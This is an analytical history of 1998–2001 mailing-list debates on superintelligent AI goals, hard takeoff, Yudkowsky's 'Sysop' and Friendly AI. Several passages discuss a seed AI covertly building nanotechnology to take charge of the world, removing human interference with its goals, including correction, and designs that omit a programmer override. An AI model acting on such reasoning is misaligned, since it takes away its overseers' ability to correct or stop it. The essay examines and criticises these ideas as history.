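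The worry about initial conditions is already in this reply. Suppose that each time an AI rewrites itself, it multiplies any error in its goals by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, an error of 1 per cent shrinks to about 0.005 per cent after fifty rewrites. With a factor of 1.1, it passes 100 per cent over the same period, and what the programmers wrote at the start decides everything that follows. Yudkowsky's remedy was to write no values, but people would still have to write an initial formulation, including rules for reasoning about unknown goals, a stock of knowledge and some way of turning conclusions into choices. If errors in values can amplify, he needed a reason why errors in these parts would not. He argued that a tight chain of logic in search of the truth would be less prone to error than a set of arbitrary and probably contradictory assertions. That may be true of errors about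 facts, but it does not address Bostrom's case of a mind that finds the moral truth and is not moved by it.

Bostrom (1998) replied on 7 December that people should first define a moral system that places great value on their own survival and on their gradual change into something more than human. They should then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by that system. They would not have to spell out every application, because a superintelligence could work out how they had meant the system to apply. He conceded that they might be doomed if they got it wrong, but he thought that safeguards could reduce the risk, such as a clause that let democratic decisions by humans or their descendants overrule the other laws.

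Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or divert. Bostrom thought the truck was still slow enough to board. He wanted people to latch on to it and get into the driver's seat, "the earlier the better", because this would become harder as it picked up speed. For the same reason, he wanted to settle the AI's motives before the process accelerated.

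They also disagreed about whether people were entitled to put human survival first. Yudkowsky said that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be immoral, as bad as torturing children to death. Bostrom replied that even if it were slightly immoral to put a premium on human survival, people should do it, because they want to survive and the universe has enough resources to allow for generosity. He also argued that protecting people was a kind of moral insurance, because if human life turned out to have great moral value, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be a catastrophe. This second argument does not depend on people wanting to live, and it is hard for someone in Yudkowsky's position to reject, since he claimed not to know what was valuable.

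The next day Bostrom told another member, John Clark, that the way to avoid coercion altogether was to choose values that would leave superintelligences with no wish to hurt people. A society in which nobody wants to commit crimes needs no police. Bostrom also said he hoped to use the Christmas holiday to write a paper on controlling a superintelligence. His paper on the ethics of advanced AI came out in 2003.

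### Whether imposed goals would last

Bostrom and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in February 1999, this time about whether a being would keep its fundamental values. Bostrom held that a being with a fundamental value by definition does not want to change it, and so would not look for ways around it. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that he was trying to abolish his own survival instinct because evolution had produced it and it was unlikely to match whatever was right. Five days later he listed the fundamental values he had held so far: to eat, sleep and survive, then to serve humanity, then to bring about a Singularity, and now to do what is right. He later made Bostrom's point himself, using the example of Gandhi and the pill.

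Bostrom answered that fundamental values can change, as they do at puberty, but that nobody changes them by rational choice. He added that calling a value fundamental does not make it so. Yudkowsky asked whether "fundamental" then meant anything more than "whatever doesn't change". His complaint was fair, but his own list has a similar problem. He expected a considerable time to pass before an AI came under logical pressure to give up "do what is right". That is also a lasting value, though a vague one, and Bostrom thought it was almost empty. People are weak evidence either way, since they lack a clearly defined supergoal and cannot edit their own minds.

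Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, gave a more technical reason to expect imposed goals to disappear. He imagined two AIs that differ only in why they favour joy. Bostrom's AI starts with the goal of maximising joy, with no justification attached. Yudkowsky's AI favours joy as a conclusion from interim reasoning and from what it knows about pleasure and pain. Both have precautions, such as not harming humans, and at first they make the same choices. Then each AI redesigns its goal system. Yudkowsky had come to think that a goal could be just a clumsy way of storing a decision for later use, and that his AI would probably replace the whole mechanism early on. Yudkowsky's AI could translate its reasons into the new design, but Bostrom's would have only a bare statement to carry over. It might discard that statement as a leftover of the old mechanism, then assemble new goals from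 knowledge that nobody had prepared for the purpose.

The example is a good argument for giving an AI reasons along with its goals, but a weaker argument that imposed goals cannot last. An AI that wants to maximise joy has a motive to ensure that its next version does too, and Bostrom's AI loses its goal only because it neglects to do this. Yudkowsky's AI was open to a similar accident, since it would shut down if it had not thought the change through. He added that if either designer had done the job properly, the AI would have asked for advice before changing its goals.

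By then the disagreement was partly about engineering. Bostrom had offered a compromise in which an AI would start with respect for human rights as a default value and could revise it once it was wise enough to know what it was doing. If an objective morality existed, the AI would discover it and change its values accordingly. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with that outcome, though he worried that the AI might go insane over a conflict between the initial goal and its own interim version of it. He would be "a lot happier" if Bostrom adjusted the AI's knowledge and rules of thumb until it arrived at the interim goals he wanted. This concedes that programmers can influence where the AI ends up. (Yudkowsky accepted default goals in 2000, for the case in which life turns out to have no objective meaning.)

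### A tool, and goals that belong to someone

Billy Brown, another member of the list, had proposed a way to avoid the problem during the December argument. He agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of humans could impose durable constraints on such a complex self-modifying system, and he asked why anyone should build a seed AI. He thought it would be extremely dangerous and would require its makers to solve the problem of sentience with merely human minds. He argued that a non-sentient AI built along similar lines would be simpler and safer, and that people could use it as a powerful tool on many problems, including writing better AIs. It would improve more gradually, but its makers could finish it much sooner, perhaps soon enough for people to enhance their own intelligence before an AI could take over the world.

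Brown's plan would make the speed premise false by design. Its weak point is that people would use the tool to write better AIs. If they direct each step, they keep control but limit the pace, and a less careful group could use the same tool to build the seed AI Brown wanted to avoid. The plan therefore works only if the careful users stay ahead until enhanced humans can cope with whatever comes next.

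In March 1999, Dan Fabulich found a gap in the logic of the interim goal system. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999) argued that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value", as Yudkowsky used them, left out the possibility that a goal has value to one agent and not to another. Fabulich's goals are real and matter to Fabulich, but they need not matter to anyone else. Universal worthlessness cancels out of the calculation, but this possibility does not, because it gives each agent reasons to do particular things, which may differ between agents.

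Fabulich illustrated this with an AI that breaks him down for spare parts. The AI may consider the result good and Fabulich may consider it bad, and if values are relative to agents, both are correct. He would then be right not to support building such an AI, however well it reasoned.

Yudkowsky replied a few hours later that the published section was out of date and that he had separated interim goals from objective morality. He said the AI only had to assume that one option in any choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. That explains how an AI could run without initial goals even if values are relative. But Fabulich had asked why he should want someone to build it, and that addition makes his question harder to answer, because the AI may judge it most correct to use him for spare parts.

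The next day Yudkowsky stated the opposing view himself. The list was discussing whether the first "Power", a term from Vinge's fiction for a superintelligent being, should be an AI or an enhanced human, and who could be trusted in that position. Yudkowsky said that he and another member, Lee Daniel Crocker, would do nothing irrevocable until they were intelligent enough to have reached the same truth from any starting point. He said everyone else had to weigh two dangers: that "late-term Powers are sensitive to the initial conditions", and that a transhuman at an early stage might run amok. He was worried about the early stage. But if late-term Powers are sensitive to their initial conditions, minds with different starting points may not reach the same truth, and the choice of the first mind has a permanent effect.

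Yudkowsky had also noticed that an error in the AI's goals could lock itself in. In a message later that day, he quoted from an unpublished section of *Coding a Transhuman AI* that listed precautions for an AI that was still fallible. One was that a human should review any change to the goal system, since a small error "can amplify itself because you won't want to change it back". This is the mechanism behind the persistence premise, but he treated it as a problem for the period when the AI was immature. The precautions were to last as long as the AI could keep them and to end once superintelligence had made their justification obsolete.

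### Nanotechnology and the case for haste

Yudkowsky's indifference to goal design also rested on a forecast about weapons. On 2 December 1998 Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that as technology advances, it takes fewer resources either to cause a Singularity or to destroy the world, until a single person with nanotechnology can do either. Yudkowsky thought that even a small group that seized all the nanotechnology first would need so many researchers that one of them would cheat. A month later Yudkowsky said the most likely ways for the world to end were "grey goo", meaning runaway replicating machines that consume the Earth, and a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology. Brown thought this too gloomy and said that the people at the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, took the danger seriously.

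Others shared Yudkowsky's fear of war. In a conference paper archived by the Foresight Institute, Mark Gubrud described how new weapons could make nuclear arsenals vulnerable, shorten warning times and reward whoever struck first. But few people drew conclusions as drastic as Yudkowsky's. In September 1999 he said that if the company Zyvex developed nanotechnology, he would favour its "immediately conquering the world" to keep anyone else from getting the technology.

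In March 1999 Yudkowsky estimated the odds of the race, giving humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of "making it", and probably less. A member who wrote as den Otter quoted the estimate in reply.

| Event | Earliest date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| War with nanotechnology | 2003 | before 2015 |
| A seed AI reaches superintelligence | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human becomes the first Power | 2025 | 2040 |

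On both sets of dates, the war comes before the AI, and an enhanced human comes about two decades after it. Yudkowsky asked den Otter whether he now saw "why I'm not being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". Den Otter did not, because he thought Yudkowsky overrated the danger of weapons, which he saw as fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and underrated the danger of minds beyond anyone's control. He would rather have no Singularity than be at the mercy of someone else's Power, and he wanted to delay it until he could become a Power himself, if necessary from a refuge on Mars.

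Yudkowsky answered that if only one human could become a Power, everyone would sabotage everyone else, and den Otter's chance of being that human could not exceed one in a hundred. Given a choice between "ravenous goo" and a Power, he would bet on the Power's benevolence, because the goo was certain to eat him. He concluded that building an AI Power as fast as possible gave anyone the best absolute chance of getting what they wanted, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. The same day, he called how the Powers would treat people a "fifty-fifty coinflip", but said this route was still ten times more likely to end well than all other routes combined. That month, *LIST: Singularitarians*, which announced a new mailing list, described its members as interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible".

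Yudkowsky's dates favour speed, but they do not by themselves justify ignoring the AI's goals. Suppose that each year of delay carries a 10 per cent risk of a fatal war (the figure is not his). If the AI would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of treating humanity well, a year spent on its goals is worthwhile once it raises that chance to about 56 per cent. If the work could make good treatment certain, it would justify a delay that reduced humanity's chance of surviving until then by almost half. Delay is a pure loss only if the programmers cannot change the chance of good treatment, which Yudkowsky believed and Bostrom denied.

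## 2000: how the choice of goals came to matter

On 28 April 1999, Yudkowsky noted that he might be able to map out the full path to the Singularity. He developed the idea into a long document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which he revised until April 2001. *The Plan to Singularity* called for a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that the AI would exist before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology.

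To judge which technology could arrive first, he estimated a date for each, assuming that progress continued at its current rate and that none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040. He thought that money and programmers could speed up AI, but that uploading would be much harder to speed up.

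He hoped to gain the ten years by getting an industry to do most of the work. Volunteers would build an open-source AI that helped programmers write and debug software, and companies would adopt it to save money. Later versions would understand more and more of their own code. A research team would then turn the best version into a seed AI called Elisson and, if necessary, rent a supercomputer for a few days to run it.

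Yudkowsky expected the rest to happen fast and out of sight. He still saw very little chance that the AI would stop at human level. It would soon be able to take over the leadership of the project and to invent nanotechnology. The project would keep a small laboratory in its basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins, so that the AI would not attract attention by renting one. With that equipment, he guessed, the AI would need a couple of days to develop machines that could copy themselves. The machines would spread quietly for a few more hours, until there were "enough tiny guardians to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots". (He added that he was no expert on nanotechnology and could be totally wrong.)

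Yudkowsky planned for one AI to take charge of the world within days, but he wrote little about what goals it should have. He asked for an interim goal system and some precautions, and he expected the finished AI to decide for itself what to do next. His rule for choosing between actions was to multiply the probability of each future by its value and add up the results. In his example the futures were "nanowar" and "Singularity", and he did not distinguish between an AI that treats people well and one that does not.

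He considered whether minds that began as humans might turn out nicer than minds that began as programs. He argued that even if they did, a fight between supporters of uploading and supporters of AI would make both technologies less likely and a war more likely. That is a good reason not to sabotage a rival project, but it doesn't justify neglecting the AI's goals, since a team can write better instructions for its own AI without fighting anyone.

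### Reasoning by cases

On 12 March 2000 Yudkowsky reopened his argument with den Otter, who had just told the Extropians that advanced technology would probably kill everyone and that escaping into space looked like the only way to survive. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) still held that nobody can coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, but he now asked what such a mind would do if nothing else determined its goals.

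If some force pushes every advanced mind towards the same ultimate goals, people can do nothing about the outcome, whether the mind started as a human or as a program. If there is no such force, a mind can go on following the instructions it was built with "for lack of anything better to do", which Yudkowsky called momentum.

If intelligent minds do not converge on the same goals, the AI's starting instructions determine the future. The AI would not gain new goals by becoming more intelligent, and people would be too far behind it to correct the ones it had. Two equally intelligent AIs with different instructions would therefore produce lastingly different futures. In 1998 Yudkowsky had warned programmers against arbitrary goals because he expected a superintelligence to replace them with correct ones, a reason that no longer holds if there are no correct goals.

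The possibility of convergence also drops out of the programmers' decision. If *c* is the probability that all advanced minds converge, the expected advantage of instructions *I* over instructions *J* is

$$c \cdot 0 + (1-c)\,[V(I)-V(J)],$$

where *V* measures how well people fare if the AI keeps the instructions. The formula is not Yudkowsky's, but it fits what he wrote on 26 March: he would prepare instructions even though he thought it 90 per cent likely that he would end up "looking like an idiot" for trying to control any of this. With *c* at 0.9, good instructions are worth only a tenth of what they would be worth if minds never converged, but they are still worth writing.

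In Yudkowsky's 1999 calculation for an AI without built-in goals, the possibility that nothing has any value had no effect on the result. In March 2000, it was the only possibility in which the programmers' choice made a difference. Yudkowsky told den Otter on 13 March that if the AI found no objective purpose, a future designed to make people happy was by definition not objectively inferior to any other, so the programmers could suggest it as a default.

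He still said that any objective purpose would take precedence over altruism. The only change was that he now wanted a plan in case no such purpose existed.

Yudkowsky's plan was a single overseeing AI called the Sysop, after the system operators who ran computer networks. It would let everyone upload and improve themselves but stop them from harming each other. To do this, it would have to stay more intelligent than any of them and either keep stronger physical defences or let them act on the outside world only through itself. Yudkowsky doubted that this would feel confining, since people could carry out any harmless wish as easily as if they were the Sysop. He thought someone could realistically build a seed AI with such instructions before 2015.

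### "Who monitors the Sysop?"

In his reply, den Otter agreed that nobody could do anything about goals on which all minds converge. But he did not trust momentum to keep the Sysop looking after people. It could decide at any time that it had better things to do. A flaw in its human design or a simple glitch could turn it into almost anything, even if it discovered nothing about morality. He asked "Who monitors the Sysop?" and argued that it would have made sure nobody was strong enough to stop it.

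Den Otter thus raised the possibility, missing from Yudkowsky's two cases, that a mind might neither converge on shared goals nor keep the ones it has. Its starting instructions would then matter only for a while, so Yudkowsky's second case also depends on the premise that goals persist.

He also accused Yudkowsky of inconsistency, because if only an unrestricted superintelligence could discover what was right, no human could know that the Sysop should prevent harm. Yudkowsky answered that his instructions were only suggestions, for use if the AI discovered no other motives. That removes the inconsistency, but it would leave people unprotected if an objective purpose turned out to require their deaths. Yudkowsky accepted this, and he and den Otter agreed that an AI's motivations were "a coinflip".

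Yudkowsky had considered giving the programmers an override but decided against it, because he thought the social anxiety caused by planning one would do more harm than leaving it out. "We'll just have to get it right the first time," he wrote, adding that he meant a design that tolerates flaws rather than a flawless one. He said that if the Sysop did not turn on people in the first few hours, they would be safe forever.

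Den Otter pointed out on 15 March that a few hours could be thousands or even millions of years for the Sysop, "plenty of time to mutate beyond recognition". Yudkowsky answered the same day that the number of chances for things to go wrong is finite. Three days later den Otter replied that the longer something exists, the more chances it has to go wrong.

Either man could be right, depending on how the risk changes over time. Suppose the Sysop has a 5 per cent chance of losing its goals in its first period of self-improvement. If every later period is just as risky, the goals have about a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving a hundred periods. If each period is half as risky as the one before, they have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect the risk to fall. He thought the AI would soon finish all the reasoning that bears on basic goals, and that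 any later revision would be in "the sixth decimal place". Den Otter thought the search for an objective morality might never end.

If the risk falls as the Sysop matures, a Sysop that did a million years of thinking in its first few hours would pass through most of the danger early, as Yudkowsky said. But the dangerous period would end before people could notice an error and act on it.

Yudkowsky's better answer concerned the Sysop's motives. Den Otter argued that even humans can change their supergoals, so a superintelligence certainly could, and that the Sysop might rebuild itself to live for pleasure. Yudkowsky replied that the existing Sysop would have to make that change, and would do so only if it served the goals it already had. A pleasure-seeking Sysop might approve of the change, but it would not yet exist to influence the decision. Yudkowsky later illustrated this reasoning with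 Gandhi and the pill. It is a good argument that a mind will not abandon its supergoals on purpose, but it does not cover accidents. Yudkowsky granted that an AI with a badly designed goal system might go wrong in the way den Otter feared, though he expected that anyone able to build the AI would by then know how to make its goals robust.

### Pauses, several overseers and the odds

Den Otter suggested a compromise in which the AIs would bring everyone up to roughly the same level and then shut themselves down. Yudkowsky had considered a similar plan, in which a seed AI would stop improving itself before it could discover an objective morality, give uploaded humanity a couple of thousand millennia of subjective time to enjoy itself, and then continue. He rejected the idea because the AI would be unsure whether stopping was right and could settle the question by upgrading itself a little further.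 In his view, an instruction was stable only if the AI would come up with it again after someone deleted it.

That test is demanding, which is why he did not want to rely on a list of rules. He hoped that the seed AI would understand the wishes behind his suggestions well enough to supply any suggestions he had missed. But to restore a deleted instruction because of those wishes, the AI must still care about the people who hold them. It cannot regenerate that concern through understanding alone, unless minds converge on it.

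Den Otter also proposed building three to ten independent Sysops and acting only on commands that a majority supported, as passenger jets do with their main computers. If each of three Sysops has an independent 10 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that two or more are flawed is 2.8 per cent. If they are copies, they share any flaw, and the risk stays at 10 per cent. Yudkowsky asked what a designer could do with a group of minds that he could not do with one, and he saw the preference for a group as a human prejudice. Independent checking is one answer, but it requires separate teams to finish at nearly the same time, which is unlikely if the first AI takes off in hours.

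Yudkowsky thought that uploading would also lead to a single winner. The first upgraded human able to rewrite their own source code would see the need to build a Sysop before anyone else did, and would end up as "the One Power". If a thousand people uploaded themselves together, each would therefore have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming that winner. He compared this with a chance of at least 30 per cent that a Sysop would work, and told the list that nothing else was relevant.

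When den Otter asked where the 30 per cent came from, Yudkowsky admitted to pulling it "out of thin air", then defended a range of 10 to 70 per cent. He argued that a lower figure would require definite knowledge that hostile objective goals exist or that stable goals are impossible, which nobody had. This does not follow, because success requires avoiding both obstacles. If they are independent and each is 70 per cent likely, the chance of avoiding both is 9 per cent, even though neither is close to certain. Den Otter accepted the range as reasonable, if somewhat optimistic, but stressed that there were "no backups and no second chances". Yudkowsky agreed and said that this was still the best chance his actions could affect.

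### The Singularity Institute and the question of friendliness

On 22 July 2000 Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians list, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta, Georgia. Atkins provided the initial funding. Yudkowsky had estimated in *The Plan to Singularity* that such an organisation would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years.

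The Institute dropped much of that plan. Yudkowsky now thought a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had assumed, so a private research team would design it in three stages, without an open-source industry. The question of goals became more pointed because a small, identifiable group would write the AI's initial instructions, and other members of the list could ask them what those would be.

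In September, a thread of congratulations to "Eli" and "Brian" turned into a long argument about why an AI would want to be friendly. A member posting as Zero Powers said that in the AI's place he would feel exploited by far lesser minds who wanted help with their puny problems. Yudkowsky replied that he would feel that way because he was an evolved human. Lorrey objected that an AI made by humans would also be a product of evolution. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had shaped the AI's makers, and that nobody could assume the AI would share the behaviour evolution had given them.

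This removes resentment as a reason for the AI to be hostile, but it also gives it no reason to be kind. Yudkowsky's answer was that the AI would have the goal of being friendly to people because "the programming team put it there," although two years earlier he had told programmers never to do such a thing.

Hal Finney gave a practical reason why people would have to choose an AI's first goals. He expected an AI to be a clever coding aid first, then as smart as an ordinary human, and only later a genius. People would have to direct it in the early phases, because it could no more choose its own goals than EURISKO or Cyc could. Finney thought a system that "chooses its own goals" was close to a contradiction, since choosing requires some ranking of the options. Yudkowsky agreed about the early phases, provided that none of them passed too quickly.

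Yudkowsky complained for weeks that nobody else distinguished supergoals from subgoals. He explained that once an AI is intelligent enough, programmers can tell it what to achieve but not how. If friendliness is the AI's supergoal, the AI has no other aim for friendliness to obstruct. Someone who worries that a friendly AI will rebel against its instructions is imagining that it has one.

Yudkowsky concluded from this on 14 September that if people interfere with an AI whose goal is to be friendly to them, it will remove the interference but not the people. He therefore expected the Sysop to invent nanotechnology and make itself independent of human interference. He thought this followed so obviously that nobody would need to put it in the instructions. The reasoning is sound if the supergoal is right, but if the supergoal is slightly wrong, any attempt to correct it is also interference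 that the AI will remove.

Participants in the thread also disagreed about how fast the takeoff would be. Eugene Leitl, another member, asked what would happen if a seed AI took only five minutes to reach "god status" and seize the global networks. He expected rogue programs to spread through the network, compete with one another, improve rapidly and kill everyone as a precaution. J. R. Molloy replied that extinction would be worth it for something so wonderful. Samantha Atkins saw no need for the AIs to kill anyone, and proposed acting as if the change would be slower, since that might give people some control for longer. Lorrey bet on a long period in which people would gradually add to their own minds.

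Leitl's scenario is at least as fast as Yudkowsky's, but no programmer's instructions decide the future in it. Competition between the programs shapes their goals, and the winner need not want anything that a human wrote down. Yudkowsky agreed that self-improvement would eliminate the other contestants, and recalled defending the idea alone against "the legions of Hansonians". But Leitl expected the winner to branch out into many kinds of AI, and Yudkowsky asked which supergoal would make it do that. The starting instructions are decisive only if somebody designed the winning AI and it acts on that design.

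### The post of 14 September

In the same post of 14 September, Yudkowsky wrote that, unlike two years earlier, he now believed programmers could give an AI default goals for the case in which there is no "meaning of life". The interim goals would still appear, but they could be part of a coherent whole. He also decided that he would have to drop his other work at some point and write a web page about Friendly AI, which he did the following year.

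He cited his own mind as evidence that the defaults would last. While he thought interim goals were enough, he professed no others. Then he adopted one set of goals for an objective morality and another for a subjective one, and the second set did not merge into the first. This gave him "some confidence" that the same would happen in a seed AI. The evidence is thin because it comes from one person over a short time, and he had already replaced his fundamental values several times.

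The change was also smaller than it sounds. On 6 September Yudkowsky had said that if an objective morality exists, the initial suggestions "will get junked anyway". He still expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to act on moral truth if there was any, a view Bostrom had disputed in 1998. But on 14 September he said he could write a complete set of Sysop instructions immediately if necessary, though they would need some dangerous shortcuts, mostly relying temporarily on trustworthy people.

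### The story as Yudkowsky told it in 2008

Yudkowsky described the same change eight years later in a series of autobiographical posts. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls believing in 2000 that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was, so nobody could have a legitimate reason to oppose it. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He first thought that respecting their preferences would not be particularly right in a meaningless universe. But those people would have a motive to support a rival project, and the conflict would interfere with doing right if life did have a meaning.

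Yudkowsky thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Institute and would probably prefer not to die. He did not want Atkins to regret helping, so he began to work out a fallback morality, which he saw as a patch for a tiny hole in a perfect theory. This work made him think for the first time about how to write a morality into a program, and he credits his later views to it, not to his reasons for starting it.

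The posts from 2000 do not fit this chronology. Yudkowsky was already proposing default instructions to den Otter on 12 March, but the Institute did not exist until July. Atkins might have prompted the idea before he funded anything, or Yudkowsky might have merged two separate moments. Yudkowsky showed no sign of wanting default goals in March 1999, so the change probably came within the next twelve months.

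Yudkowsky remembered coming to the idea that the choice of goals mattered on his own, while thinking about a friend, but others on the mailing list had been pressing it on him for more than a year. Bostrom had suggested default values in February 1999, and a month later Fabulich had asked why he should support an AI that might take him apart. The motive Yudkowsky remembered does appear in the old posts, but it involves den Otter rather than Atkins. On 14 March 2000 Yudkowsky said that he was trying to get all the major Extropians to agree on one course of action, and he had presented the Sysop as den Otter's best way to get what he wanted.

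The accounts also differ about what Yudkowsky had believed before. In a December 2004 message, he said he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. But in 1999 and 2000 he had repeatedly put the chance that they would treat people well at about one in two. *That Tiny Note of Discord* is closer to the old posts, since it says he expected a superintelligence to do what was right, and he had always acknowledged that this might not be good for humans.

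In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated his full change of mind to late 2002, when he realised that he had not updated his plans for six years and that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready." He expressed no such doubt in his posts from 2000. When den Otter remarked that a self-improving AI would be safe only if its makers got the basics right, Yudkowsky replied, "I'll answer for that."

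## 2001: the full argument in Creating Friendly AI

In October 2000, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* was still an unpublished section of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. It was nearly as long as a book by the time the Singularity Institute released version 1.0 on 15 June 2001. *Creating Friendly AI* describes how to build an AI that stays benevolent, and it gives Yudkowsky's fullest account up to then of why the first AI to take off would determine the future.

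He was writing partly for people who expected a slower takeoff, including Ben Goertzel, a mathematician whose company, Webmind, was developing AI for the internet. On 1 October 2000, Goertzel wrote on the SL4 mailing list that he was not very worried about an AI turning evil for reasons of its own. He thought internet AIs would have no built-in urge for aggression because they would develop by serving people, not by fighting for food as animals do. He worried more about evil humans using them.

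Three weeks later Yudkowsky told the Extropians that Goertzel seemed to imagine a Friendly AI whose intelligence rises slowly while it works inside a human economy. He hoped either to persuade Goertzel that a very fast takeoff was more likely, or to get him to agree that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. The first aim required evidence about how AI would develop, while the second required only showing that a hard takeoff was possible and that the extra precautions were a small burden compared with what they protected. *Creating Friendly AI* contains both arguments.

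### Conservative assumptions

Forecasters and engineers both like to make "conservative" assumptions, but they often err in opposite directions. Yudkowsky gives the example of a toll bridge. The conservative assumption about revenue is that half as many people as expected will cross. The conservative assumption about the structure is that ten times as many will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He applied the same contrast to AI:

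| Subject | Conservative forecast | Conservative engineering assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, and dependent on human help or real-world experience | Rapid and self-directed, perhaps with no human input |
| Starting point | Near-human intelligence | A self-modifying program without general intelligence |
| Takeoff | Months or years to pass human level | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
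| What Friendliness must survive | Small changes in the AI's intelligence and outlook | Drastic changes in both |
| Power | The AI has to cooperate with people to survive | The AI has its own nanotechnology and no need to cooperate |
| Mistakes | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | "Get it right the first time" |

The last entry repeats what Yudkowsky had told den Otter in March 2000, but he now specified zero *nonrecoverable* errors in the first version to pass human level. This anticipates the later phrase "first critical try".

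A second table adds more things that could go wrong: faulty hardware, an AI that can hide hostile thoughts, and programmers who make "fundamental philosophical errors". In this table, the optimistic assumption is that there is a single AI, and the conservative assumption is that there are many different AIs, any of which could do severe damage. Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull ahead of everything else, but he did not want a design that relied on that happening.

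To show why an unlikely scenario can deserve so much preparation, he compared an AI that controls a city's traffic with an AI that has nanotechnology. The traffic AI has the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians in its care. The other AI affects everyone alive, which in 2001 meant about six billion people. By simple arithmetic, a 0.1 per cent chance of the second scenario weighs as much as the certainty of the first:

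$$0.001 \times 6\text{ billion} = 6\text{ million} = 1 \times 6\text{ million}.$$

Counting future generations too shifts the balance much further. Yudkowsky said he was not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian. He drew only the qualitative conclusion that planners should consider a scenario's stakes as well as its probability.

The sum counts the people affected but leaves out how many of them preparation would save. If careful design could prevent a tenth of the deaths from bad traffic control but only a thousandth of the deaths from a hostile superintelligence, work on traffic would do a hundred times as much good at these odds. The bridge analogy is a partial answer to this objection. A bridge built for tanks can also carry a minivan. Similarly, an AI that stays Friendly when it has nanotechnology will probably be Friendly when it controls traffic, so the same work covers both cases.

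That is true of some precautions, such as goals that survive a rewrite of the AI's code. Others have drawbacks if the takeoff is slow. Yudkowsky mentioned a mild example, that a company does not want its data-mining system to argue with the chief executive against layoffs because they might be unFriendly. The drawbacks are more serious in policy. If AI improves over decades, public oversight and deliberate delay may be very valuable, and someone who plans only for a takeoff in hours will dismiss them. Overdesign is a good reason to build sturdier goals, but advice that would do harm in a slow takeoff is justified only if a hard takeoff is likely.

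### The evidence for speed

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky pictures an "ultrarapid takeoff" partly out of caution but also because he considers it the most probable scenario. For his reasons, he refers readers to another of his works, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. He mainly adds a point about hardware to the 1998 speed argument. A takeoff becomes possible once an AI has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code. The longer people take to write such a program, the more computing power they will have for it, so the takeoff can start while the AI is still fairly unintelligent, and it will go faster.

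This is a reason to expect a bigger jump if there is a threshold, but it does not show that there is one. In October 2000, Fabulich raised the old question of whether gains in intelligence would get harder or easier. Hanson again pointed to the rise in human IQ scores, which looked linear, but those scores came from people who could not redesign their own brains.

In May 2001 Spike Jones, a member of the Extropians list, asked whether a seed AI built that year would have enough computers available for a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that the internet already had enough "poorly defended" computing power for a transhuman mind. Robert Bradbury, another member, estimated that a human brain performs 10^16 operations per second or more, and that the internet had 10^10 machines performing 10^9 operations per second each. By those figures, the AI would have to take over at least one machine in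 a thousand to match a human brain. Bradbury doubted that it could reach that many, because most machines were behind firewalls.

Bradbury's count of machines was generous. In *Creating Friendly AI* Yudkowsky suggests a billion computers, though he admits that nobody knows the number. The AI would need one in ten of those machines if it required the 10^17 operations per second that he had allowed for the brain in 1996.

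### Samantha Atkins and the slow path

The thread about hardware began on 24 May 2001 with a jibe from Yudkowsky, who said that a "significant faction" considered the idea of a slow Singularity silly. He expected the world's last hunter-gatherers to become transhuman on the same day as he did. People on the list meant different things by "slow". Lorrey had described a fast Singularity as one that takes days, weeks or months once a smarter-than-human mind exists. Natasha Vita-More, an artist on the list, had described a "slow, soft" one in which people and machines cooperate so closely that the machines never leave humans far behind.

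Samantha Atkins objected that the fast path assumed a lot of "friggin magic". People would have to build a superintelligence, not just an AI, and make it wise and Friendly. A miscalculation would be catastrophic. Atkins thought gradually augmenting humans might be the only way to avoid massive destruction and terror, and the best way to keep what was good in human evolution, such as compassion.

Yudkowsky replied that the only assumption behind the fast path was that an AI above some threshold "flashes off to superintelligence". On the slow path, he said, an AI would reach human level and then stay there for the next fifty years. That is a caricature, since an AI could improve steadily over those fifty years. He also saw no connection between the speed of a takeoff and Friendliness. The two questions are separate, but his plan needed a good answer to both, and Atkins was asking how likely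 that was. In a second message, Atkins doubted that anyone could produce an AI that was fast, Friendly and wise in the time he had in mind, and added that even if someone did, most people might not be happy with the result.

Yudkowsky next considered whether a deliberately slow Singularity would reduce the danger. The only benefit he saw was that programmers would have longer to work with a near-human version of the AI, and they should not need the time if they had designed its goals well. An unFriendly AI, he argued, would refuse to slow down, so the plan would fail just when people needed it. If all the Friendly AIs agreed to wait, someone would eventually create an unFriendly one that did not, and a smart Friendly AI might refuse to wait for that reason. He also expected the news to get out, the public to panic and policymakers to postpone their decision for ever.

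The point about refusal is a strong objection to relying on a finished AI to hold itself back, but not to people taking longer before they build an AI capable of refusing. Programmers would use the extra time to find out whether the AI's goals are sound, so they can do without it only if they can already tell.

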